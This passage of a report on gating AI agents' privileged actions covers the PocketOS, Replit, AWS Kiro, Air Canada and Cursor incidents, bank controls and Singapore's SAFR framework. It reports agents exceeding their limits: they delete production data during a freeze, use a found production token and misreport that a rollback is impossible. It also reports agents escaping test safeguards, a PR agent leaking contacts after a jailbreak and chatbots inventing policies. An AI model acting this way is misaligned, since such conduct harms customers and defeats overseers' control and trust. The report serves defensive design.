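So a company on Railway could reasonably worry less about agents deleting volumes than about agents changing the data in them. It could give the agent a database login that can read and add records but can't delete or overwrite them. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway add a trigger to its standard database, which is a rule inside the database that reacts to destructive commands. If the trigger blocked those commands, it would block them for people as well as agents.

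### Replit's code freeze

An earlier case shows more clearly that an agent can break a restriction that exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live system. Lemkin posted that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production.

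In an ordinary software team, a freeze is an agreement not to change a live system for a while. Lemkin's agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without a person's approval, but it evidently still had access to change the database, because its commands worked. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to withdraw that access until Lemkin restored it. The same commands would then have returned an error message.

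Lemkin's ban on all changes plainly covered deleting the data, whereas PocketOS's rule about git arguably did not cover Railway. This makes Replit the better evidence that a model can break an instruction that fits the case exactly. The agent attributed its behaviour to "panicking" over empty query results, an explanation that deserves as much caution as the confession at PocketOS.

Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so an agent can destroy the development copy while building a feature without affecting customers' data.

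The PocketOS incident shows that separate environments aren't enough by themselves. The company's agent was working in a staging environment when it used a token that reached production. Credentials have to be separated too, so that nothing the agent can find in development gives access to the live system. PocketOS's agent also ran a far newer model than Lemkin's did, one that Crane describes as the best on sale. Better models may make such mistakes less often, but nine months of progress evidently hadn't eliminated them.

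### The case against blaming the agent

Railway's server would have carried out the deletion for a faulty script, a careless contractor or a thief with the same token. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had caused it, which is partly true because the agent went well beyond its task. But a company that blames the agent might replace the model and leave the token in the file.

Critics blamed PocketOS instead. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, reported complaints that the company had given the agent too much access. One user in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, wrote that others should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key "in a random file". The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed a decision to let an agent into production.

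Crane replied to the critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That fairly answers the claim that someone deliberately let the agent into production, because he says its task was in staging. But it is a weak defense on security, since an agent that can read a developer's files and run commands has, in practice, every credential in those files. PocketOS had also kept no recent copy of its data anywhere else, even though, by Crane's account, Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

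Crane later conceded part of this, writing in a reply quoted by PC Gamer, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compared PocketOS to a driver who has paid for airbags and discovers in a crash that the car has none. The comparison fits the token well, since Crane says he'd never have stored it had he known what it could do, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process didn't make the token's scope obvious. It fits the backups less well, because the documentation included a warning about them.

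The agent also can't be fully excused. A contractor who hit a login problem in a test system would be unlikely to search for somebody else's key and use it to delete a volume. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues, in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, that each agent needs its own account, with the least access its work requires and its own audit trail. Check Point sells security products, but the advice fits this case. Railway received a valid token with no sign that an agent was using it, so it couldn't have applied a stricter rule to agents even if one had existed.

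PocketOS and Replit are two well-publicised cases, and they can't show how common this kind of damage is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* tries to count it, using 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from sources such as news stories, incident databases and developers' discussions. Cyera kept 344 that it could verify and considered relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

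Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The count also depends on what Cyera accepted as harm. РИАМО, citing another Russian outlet, reports that Cyera found actual damage in only 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. Because nobody knows how many agents were in use over those years, a company can't use the 188 cases to estimate how likely its own agent is to delete something. Public reports probably leave out many small accidents that companies fixed quietly, and they may over-represent dramatic ones.

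According to РИАМО, the agents in the 344 cases almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the cases. That assumes the person confirming would have recognised the danger. At PocketOS, they would have seen a web request containing a long volume ID, with nothing to show that it was a production volume.

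## Administrator access: the AWS Kiro outage and the banks' response

PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant to give it. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. In December 2025, engineers let one of these tools, the coding agent Kiro, make changes to a live system, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blames the permissions, but one of its senior employees faults the engineers for letting an agent fix a problem by itself.

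### What happened to Cost Explorer

The newspaper's February 2026 report based its account of the outage on four unnamed people. They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is roughly the servers and settings a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a normal repair in testing, where no customer depends on it, but in production customers have to wait until the new one works.

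Amazon replied the next day. It identified the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see and manage their AWS spending, and said the disruption affected only one of AWS's 39 regions (geographic areas where it runs its services). According to a company statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that region is in mainland China.

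Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. That suggests little harm, although some customers may have found the tool down and tried again the next day. An AWS outage two months earlier was far worse, lasting 15 hours and taking many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT. The December case is still useful because a production change went through without the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires.

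Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then wrote in a blog post that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". These statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the event hit an internal system outside AWS. Amazon hasn't described the event, so other companies can't learn much from it.

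### User error or agent error

Amazon said the December interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two explanations call for different gates. If the problem was Kiro's choice to delete a live environment, the natural gate would hold an agent's production deletions until a second person approves them. If the problem was the role (the set of permissions attached to an account), AWS should fix the role, and any new check should apply to people as well as agents, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment.

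But the accounts are compatible, since an agent can make a bad choice that a badly configured role permits. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro chose the deletion. It explains why the deletion was possible but not why it was attempted, so its further claim that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" is much less convincing. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures that would let an outsider check.

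Other companies can choose a gate without settling this dispute. If misconfigured roles are as ordinary as Amazon suggests, a company should assume it has some too, which is a good reason not to let agents inherit its existing roles.

Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. The public accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned these requests off. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests they were off. Even when they are on, the requests go to the engineer running Kiro, so they can't replace a second reviewer.

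### How one engineer's permissions defeat a rule for two people

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve changes to production, but exempts Ana, who is on call tonight, so that she can fix emergencies without waking a colleague. The exemption relies on Ana's judgement. Ana starts an agent on her computer, and the agent uses her credentials. When it tries to delete an environment, the access system treats the request as Ana's and applies her exemption, so the deletion goes ahead without review by a second engineer, and possibly without review by Ana.

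Amazon hasn't explained why its engineers didn't need a second approval, so this may not be exactly what happened there. But this kind of inheritance is standard. According to AWS's documentation, its own MCP server uses the customer's credentials, so its requests need the same permissions as the customer's direct requests.

The first remedy is to give each agent its own identity. In customer guidance from April 2026, AWS recommends creating separate roles for agents, with narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles. The access system can then let an employee delete an environment but stop the employee's agent from doing so, and the log records which of them tried.

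Giving the agent a separate identity can also open a loophole. If Ana starts an agent that proposes a change from its own account, and she approves the change from hers, the system counts two accounts even though only one person was involved. A two-person approval rule therefore has to require an approver other than the person who started the agent.

AWS also describes how to limit a role that somebody has configured too generously. Call the actions that the role allows *R*. The security team can set a permission boundary *B*, which is a ceiling on what the role can ever do. When the agent takes on the role for a particular task, it can also accept a session policy *S*, a temporary restriction for that task. The agent can then perform only the actions that appear in all three sets:

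*allowed actions = R ∩ B ∩ S*

If *R* contains reading, writing and deleting, *B* contains reading and writing, and *S* contains only reading, the agent can only read. This is still true if an administrator carelessly adds more permissions to *R*, so this kind of protection would help against a role with "broader permissions than expected".

It is least complete for tools like Kiro. AWS explains that customers can't change how a ready-made coding assistant behaves while it runs, so they can't add a session policy for each task and have to rely on the role and its permissions boundary. If the assistant uses the developer's own role, a boundary on that role restricts the developer too. A separate agent role avoids this, but the developer still has to select it.

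The second remedy is short-lived credentials. AWS's sample code requests credentials that last one hour. If PocketOS's token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But a short lifetime does little against mistakes the agent makes while the credential is valid. AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, so the credential's permissions also have to be narrow.

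### A block with a way around it

AWS offers another way to treat agents differently from people who share their role. Its managed MCP servers attach a label to each request they pass on. A company can write a rule that lets a developer delete files but blocks the same deletion when the label is present. In its March 2026 introduction to these labels, AWS gives the example of an agent that can read stored files but not delete them.

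AWS acknowledges that Kiro and similar assistants can bypass the server by running ordinary commands, as agents can with Railway's server. A deletion sent that way carries no label, so the rule doesn't stop it. If the role itself lacks permission to delete, the deletion fails either way. A company can also remove the agent's ability to run commands, though that makes a coding agent much less useful.

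An update can also disable a customer's block. Some customers had denied access to AWS's MCP server with rules that named the server's own actions. AWS has since changed how it authorises requests and warns in its documentation that those rules "no longer have any effect", though they still read "Deny" in the old policy. Administrators can detect the problem by having the agent attempt a forbidden deletion in a test account after each such change, once through the MCP server and once from the command line.

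### What Amazon says it changed

Amazon names only one safeguard in its post, mandatory peer review for production access, although it says it introduced "numerous" others. It also told the Financial Times about staff training. It hasn't said publicly whether its engineers' agents now have separate identities or short-lived credentials, the two measures AWS recommends to customers.

"Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague reviews each change before it reaches production, or only that a colleague reviews whether an engineer should have access at all. Reviewing each change would have meant that a second person saw Kiro's deletion before it happened. If only access is reviewed, an agent that inherits the approved access could still delete an environment without anyone else seeing the request. A company copying this safeguard should require review of each change, or at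 least of each deletion.

Either version would have been useful before December, and neither is new. Adding these measures after the outage shows that Amazon considered its earlier controls inadequate for what an engineer with a production role could do. The Decoder says the timing is hard to reconcile with calling the outage simple user error, which is a little unfair because companies often respond to user errors by making them harder to commit.

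The published AWS safeguard covers access to production, whatever tool the engineer uses. It doesn't require an extra approval for every Amazon engineer who uses AI. Amazon denied reports of such a requirement in March 2026, after a separate set of outages on its retail website.

### The banks' response to a different incident

Several large and mid-sized US banks have begun restricting their agents in similar ways, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November. Reuters' sources said the banks were reacting to experimental OpenAI models that escaped testing safeguards in July and gained access to systems at several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. None of the banks had suffered such an incident, and the sources did not cite Kiro.

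Reuters doesn't name the banks or the people who described the changes. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, which carries the same report, shows how many sources support each claim:

| Restriction | Unnamed sources |
| --- | --- |
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent, and studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials | Four |
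| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems they may use | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Testing backup processes for work such as fraud detection, in case a bank has to shut an agent down | One |

The evidence for limits on access is reasonably good, but the evidence for a limit on running time comes from one person. It is also unclear from the report how widespread these measures are. "Several" banks could mean four or fifteen, and some are only studying or reviewing a measure. Three sources said some of the access controls already existed and banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them.

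Two people spoke on the record. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" in, but he was referring to other companies' agents, not the bank's own. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US banking regulator, said agents can behave after deployment in ways nobody saw during testing. That is a good reason to monitor agents and to keep some restrictions even after a successful test.

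Detecting agents that use a person's credentials is the measure in the report closest to the problem at AWS. According to the Financial Times, the agent at AWS normally shared the engineer's permissions. A bank that gives its agents separate identities can treat such sharing as a warning sign.

The time limit is easier to overrate. It can stop an agent that has strayed from one system to the next for hours, and it reduces the cost of a task that never ends, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. To prevent fast mistakes, a bank has to restrict what the agent can do from the start.

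### Which privileged actions to block

Privileged actions range from restarting one server to rewriting a whole company's permissions, so a single rule for all of them is either too loose or too strict. Dayos blocks its help desk agent from all security and permission changes. This rule is simple to enforce, but it treats a correction to one test account the same as a change to every employee's access.

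The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is a better basis for deciding which privileged actions to block. Three criteria follow from its recommendations and from the cases, though the agencies don't offer a short test themselves.

**Does the action widen the agent's own authority?** The agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. A company should read this broadly, because an agent can gain authority by editing its role, creating a second account, issuing itself a new token, changing the list of actions that need approval, or starting another agent with more access. Any of these can undo every other block. If Ana's agent can't delete an environment but can edit its own role, it can first give itself permission to delete.

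Administrator access is the strongest case for a lasting block. A pilot is safe because it limits what the agent can do, so an agent that can change those limits is no longer in a pilot. The agent can explain what access it lacks, and Ana or a colleague can then make the change.

**Can the action disable logging or recovery?** The agencies describe an agent with permission to install security patches across an organisation's devices. A malicious insider who isn't a privileged administrator asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider could not have deleted the logs directly. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

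The agencies recommend running agents in environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Backups need similar protection, because an agent that can delete them, shorten how long they are kept, or switch off a deletion delay can turn a later, reversible mistake into a permanent one. An agent should also not be able to disable its own kill switch.

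A company also has to check that it is logging what agents do. AWS notes that customers must switch on a particular kind of logging to capture requests agents make through its managed MCP servers. Without it, the log will be incomplete even if the company blocks changes to it.

**How many systems can the action reach?** AWS advises customers to consider how much damage an agent could do outside its intended task, as well as what the task requires. Amazon says the December disruption affected one service in one region. If one role had allowed the same deletion in all 39 regions, the agent might have been able to interrupt the service worldwide.

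Limiting how far a change can spread also matters when the agent only gives advice. In the retail outages, Amazon says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake "have broader impact than it should have". A gate on the tool's own actions could not have stopped this, but首先 applying every change to a small part of the website, whether a person or an agent made it, might have. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen an internal document that linked a wider pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", and that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools.

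The count of systems should include everything that depends on the system the agent is changing. A company's login service is one system, but if it fails, employees may be unable to use fifty others.

Applied to some common actions, the criteria give results like these:

| Privileged action | Main concern | Sensible starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart one server that has a working spare | Small reach | Allow, and record it |
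| Install a tested patch on one internal server | A faulty patch could stop the server | Allow in a pilot, with a tested way back |
| Give an employee administrator rights | That person could then change many systems | Hold for someone other than the requester |
| Delete and recreate a production environment | Customers lose the service | Block until a rebuild has worked in a test |
| Shorten how long backups last | Removes recovery | Block |
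| Edit the agent's own role or approval rules | Widens its authority | Block |

The fourth row is the most likely to change. Once engineers have rebuilt the environment several times in a realistic copy, measured how long customers would wait and confirmed that the data survives, they could move the action from a block to a hold requiring a second person's approval. A better model or a clean record shouldn't change the last row.

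### What an operations agent can still do

A system administrator could fairly object that privileged actions are most of the job. An operations agent that can't restart a service, install a patch or change a setting can only suggest changes. Delay is also a security risk. Banks already have to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly because AI tools are speeding up their discovery, according to Hindustan Times. If a patch waits until Monday for an approver, attackers have the whole weekend to exploit the weakness.

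A total block may also fail in practice. AWS says that without controls, developers often let agents use their personal administrator roles. An engineer whose official agent can do nothing useful has a reason to do the same. Amazon's developers were also under pressure from management to use AI. The Financial Times reported a target for 80% of them to use it for coding at least once a week.

AWS explicitly accepts that agents may hold permission to write or delete, provided the company has considered which resources those permissions cover and what safeguards are in place. AWS benefits from this position because it sells both agents and the cloud services they operate, but the argument is sound. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are less consistent. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they also recommend ways to authenticate agents before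 "every privileged call". An organisation that followed the first recommendation literally would have almost no privileged calls to authenticate. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks makes more sense as a starting point for organisations that haven't yet built the controls.

Narrower permissions restore much of the agent's usefulness. The most cautious option is to let the agent only draft changes. At the bank BNY, one agent finds weaknesses in company systems, writes code to fix them and asks a manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which relays a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Approval still takes time, but the manager starts with a finished patch.

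For urgent repairs, a company can avoid giving an agent general administrator access by issuing a limited credential only when the agent needs it. Suppose a server is running out of disk space at 3 a.m. and the agent asks for permission to enlarge the disk. A separate system checks that the disk is nearly full, then issues a credential that can enlarge only that disk, up to a fixed size, and expires after ten minutes.

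Splitting an action in two can also help. If Kiro's role had allowed it to create environments but not delete or alter existing ones, it could have built a replacement for Cost Explorer beside the old version. An engineer could have tested the replacement, moved customers across and later deleted the old version. Meanwhile, customers would have kept whatever part of the service still worked. Running both versions costs more, and the agent needs a cap on how much it can create. A replacement also wouldn't fix a fault in data that both versions share.

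AWS suggests starting with restrictive rules and relaxing them as the logs show what an agent needs. The logs are good evidence that a permission would be useful, but not that it would be safe. If an agent tries to delete environments forty times in a month, it clearly has a use for that permission. Before allowing deletion, an engineer should read the forty refused requests and count how many would have taken down something customers were using.

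## Messages to customers: Air Canada and Cursor

A support agent that can write to customers needs restrictions even if it can't change any systems, because the company can't undo what a customer does after reading a message. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger who bought tickets relying on a wrong answer. Users of Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, announced that they were cancelling after a wrong answer spread on Reddit.

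### What Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family.

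The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, which said the discount didn't apply to requests made after travel.

Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and the return flight on 16 November. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the discounted fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November and then spent weeks emailing the airline. On 8 February 2023, almost three months after the chatbot's reply, an Air Canada representative who had received a screenshot of it admitted that it contained "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted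 the problem so it could update the chatbot.

### Why the tribunal held the airline responsible

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller doesn't take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, accepted all five points.

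Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. On this reasoning, a link to the right policy doesn't make up for a wrong answer from the chatbot.

The airline also argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

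Rivers awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the difference should have been $670.88. Rivers didn't treat the chatbot's answer as a contract, but the damages were roughly what Air Canada would have paid if it had honoured that answer.

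### How far the ruling reaches

Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decisions, and a higher court can review them. For example, the B.C. Supreme Court considered an application to review another of the tribunal's airline cases in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025).

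The evidence was also thin. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, and neither side appears to have had a lawyer. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, which sets out its contract with passengers, but didn't file the relevant part. A company that produced a clear clause might do better.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The exchange took place less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the answer may well have been text an employee had written in advance. That possibility makes the case weaker evidence about language models, but it hardly affects the reasoning on liability. Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. A company that uses an AI agent would be unwise to rely on Air Canada's failed argument.

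### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, Cursor was logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them, Reddit user BrokenToasterOven, asked support why. According to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025), "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and Cursor said it had no such policy.

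The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Several users said they were cancelling, including one who ran ten machines at once. After about three hours, the company answered on Reddit that the reply was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and that users could use several machines. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) identifies the writer as Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders. He explained that Cursor had recently changed the security of its login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts.

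Three hours is fast compared with Air Canada's three months, but it was too slow to contain the story. Nobody has published a figure for how many customers left. The error also seems to have gone beyond one email. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database quotes a New York Times report that the bot had told "several customers" about the supposed change.

Cursor's own forum suggests that the rule may not have been pure invention, although most reports describe it that way. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply that seems to come from Cursor's staff confirms that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time", but adds that the company wants to support people who own several. Users in the same thread took the logouts for a deliberate policy. A reply in another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, warns that the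 system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log the user out of one device.

So the agent may have exaggerated a real limit. This affects the choice of safeguard, because a Cursor employee who believed the forum replies might have approved Sam's email. A reviewer would have needed a single written rule on devices to check the email against.

Cursor now labels AI-written support replies, and it has fixed the logouts and refunded affected users, according to eWeek. The label addresses a fair complaint from Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who told other companies that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". But it does little to stop people from relying on a wrong answer. Both sides in the Air Canada case accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe the chatbot. The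 published accounts mention no new limit on what Cursor's agent may send.

### Agents that contact outsiders

Both of those systems were answering questions. Some newer agents also start conversations. In March 2026, an agent named Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter to promote a technology networking event. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw, software for building personal AI agents, and belonged to a team of seven agents that three people oversaw.

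According to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*, Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. The agent refused to name them, saying its media list was confidential. When the Semafor reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions instead, it handed over the other reporters' names and some of its emails with them.

Semafor doesn't report whether a person had approved the original pitch, so this isn't clear evidence that the agent sent email without approval. The disclosure came in a later reply, so approving only the first email isn't enough. Another agent on the team placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and afterwards lost its email access.

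In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had searched their Gmail account for FBI contacts and sent them an email without asking. This would be a better example if true, but Hindustan Times, which reported the claim in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, could not verify it, and the original post is no longer online. The claim is too weak to support a rule, but a company can easily check whether its own agent could do the same thing. A read-only login, as in OWASP's email example, would prevent the agent from sending email.

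### Which messages need a check

Some messages to customers, such as product recalls, need more care than others, such as delivery updates, and four properties distinguish them. A company that took IMDA's list of irreversible actions literally and held every message would treat the two alike.

The most obvious risk is that a message commits the company to something such as a payment, a delivery date or an exception to its usual terms. Blocking the agent's refund tool doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still write "we'll refund you by Friday".

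A message can also state a policy without promising anything, as Sam's email did. Policies are harder to report correctly than the status of an order, because they have exceptions and change, and the company's pages may contradict each other. Statements about the law belong in the same category. Fisher notes that New York City's MyCity chatbot drew heavy criticism for giving small business owners illegal advice.

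A company can more easily overlook an agent's reach when the agent answers customers one at a time than when it sends a newsletter to 40,000 people or publishes a help page. If the agent gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about bereavement fares, the company should count all those customers, even though each message has only one recipient.

Finally, some messages are regulated disclosures, which means the law sets their content or deadline. Depending on the country, examples include a bank's reasons for refusing a loan and a notice that customers' data has leaked. Leaving out one required sentence can break the rules even if no customer relies on the message, and a correction may arrive after the deadline. Neither the Air Canada nor the Cursor incident provides evidence for this criterion, so it is based on how the rules work.

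| Message | Why it needs care | Sensible starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Your parcel left on Tuesday" | Little, if the date comes from the order system | Send |
| "You can claim the discount after travelling" | States a policy and commits the company | Send only approved text |
| "We'll accept your return two weeks late" | Commits the company to an exception | Hold for approval |
| An email telling every customer about a new price | Commits the company and reaches many people | Hold for whoever is responsible for prices |
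| A notice that customers' data has leaked | Regulated, and reaches many people | Draft only, with sending blocked |

These criteria don't catch everything. Fisher also recalls that a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how terrible the company was. The criteria would miss the poem because it didn't commit DPD to anything or state a policy. They would also miss Gaskell's disclosure, because the problem was whose emails it contained. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, argues that emailing a customer a copy of a chat needs its own check, because even a harmless text can reach the wrong person. Code can do part of that check by comparing the recipient's address with the one in the customer's account.

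### Drafts, templates and free sending

Draft-only use stops errors that the employee reviewing the reply recognises, but plausible errors can still get through. "Within 90 days", for example, looks like a rule an airline would have. The employee is more likely to catch such an error if the draft appears next to the policy it relies on. Without the policy, they are mostly checking tone and grammar.

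With approved templates, an employee writes the messages in advance and the agent chooses which one to send. The company can enforce this without software that understands the messages. It gives the agent a sending tool that accepts only a template number and a few values, such as a name or date, and checks those values against the customer's record. The agent then can't add its own sentences, even if a customer persuades it to try. Templates also address a complaint from Marcus Merrell of the testing company Sauce Labs, quoted in eWeek, that a support bot's answers can vary from one time to the next.

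The agent can still pick the wrong template, and the template may be wrong or out of date. If an employee did write Air Canada's answer in advance, the error in that case was in the template. A bad template misleads every customer who receives it, but correcting it fixes the answer for everyone who asks later.

Templates can also leave customers without help. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a health technology company, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned response several times without solving her problem. She suspected that AI had generated it, and she stopped using the product. An agent limited to templates should pass the customer to a person after one failed answer.

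Free sending lets the agent write and send its own replies. It is the most useful option for unusual questions, but it allows the most serious failure, a false statement that nobody thought to test for. A company might allow free text only for low-risk topics such as delivery times, but a customer asking about a parcel can ask about compensation in the next message. The gate can hold replies that contain words such as "refund", "policy" or "entitled". A model can check the rest, though it may miss the same errors. Some wrong answers will still get through, so free sending suits topics where a wrong answer does little harm.

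### The objection that review defeats the purpose

If an employee has to review every message an agent writes, a support manager would be largely right to object that the support isn't automated. Suppose one message in 10,000 leads to a claim the size of Moffatt's. At a minute per message, an employee would spend about 167 hours to catch that one, which would cost far more than $812. After reading thousands of harmless drafts, the employee might still miss it.

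Review takes less time when the company checks answers instead of individual messages. Air Canada needed someone to check its answer on bereavement fares before launch and again whenever the policy changed. That might take an hour a year, no matter how many passengers ask.

Thunderbird, which makes an email program, describes a similar arrangement for its support. An AI assistant may send a complete answer by itself only for a small set of common, straightforward questions. The answer is labeled, points to the articles or steps behind it and explains how to reach a person. Any customer reply goes to the support team. Thunderbird regularly reviews the automated answers and turns off those that work badly. Another version of the same help page describes only automated suggestions that arrive while an employee reviews the request.

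Thunderbird's arrangement is sensible but unproven, because Thunderbird doesn't publish error rates. Sending customers' replies to staff helps customers who can tell that an answer is wrong or useless. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who believed the chatbot and booked a flight.

Cursor kept using AI for support. By December 2025, its internal AI help desk handled 80% of its employees' support tickets, Truell told a conference audience (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees are a safer audience to start with because a wrong answer stays inside the company and a colleague can correct it.

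A company can let the agent send messages without review one topic at a time. It could first have the agent draft every reply about device limits for a month and count how many drafts misstate the rule. If the agent misstates the rule in 1% of replies, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 drafts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 drafts therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but at 20,000 messages a month, a 1% rate would still give 200 customers a wrong answer.

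The choice of questions in the test matters as much as their number. Cursor's agent failed on a question about a fault that the company hadn't yet diagnosed, so no help page could have contained the answer. The test should include questions like that, and the agent should pass only if it says it doesn't know and hands the customer to a person.

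## Refunds and payments: limits checked before money moves

If an agent wrongly promises a refund, the company can still decide whether to honour it, but if the agent can also pay the refund, the money may be gone before anyone reads the message. Billing actions suit coded checks better than most actions because a gate can compare the amount, the recipient and the payment history with its rules. Choosing the limits is the hard part. AWS's sample rule allows refunds below $500 but includes no reason for choosing $500 rather than $50 or $5,000.

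### One payment through SAFR

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on checking what agents do in finance. MAS developed it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. MAS and its partners call their version of a gate a "governance checkpoint".

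Suppose a bank's payment agent is about to pay a business customer's $3,000 invoice from a packaging supplier. Before paying, it fills in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope would contain the amount, the supplier's account number and a list of the checks the agent made. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that the envelope then goes through.

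The agent identity component matches the agent to an entry in the bank's register. No other check runs until this one succeeds, so an unregistered agent can't pay even a genuine invoice.

The rules in the controls repository can come from regulation, the bank's policies or the customer's own mandate, which might allow payments of up to $5,000 to listed suppliers. SAFR separates generic controls, such as exposure limits, from AI-specific ones, such as checks on whether the agent's evidence is good enough (Boksic, 2026, *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*). The generic controls are deterministic, so the same payment in the same circumstances always gets the same result, while the AI-specific controls are often probabilistic.

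The disposition engine applies those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. Five factors affect how strict it is: whether anyone can reverse the payment, how large it is, how badly a mistake would hurt the customer, how sensitive the action is for regulators, and how unusual the action is. The circumstances in the last column below are hypothetical.

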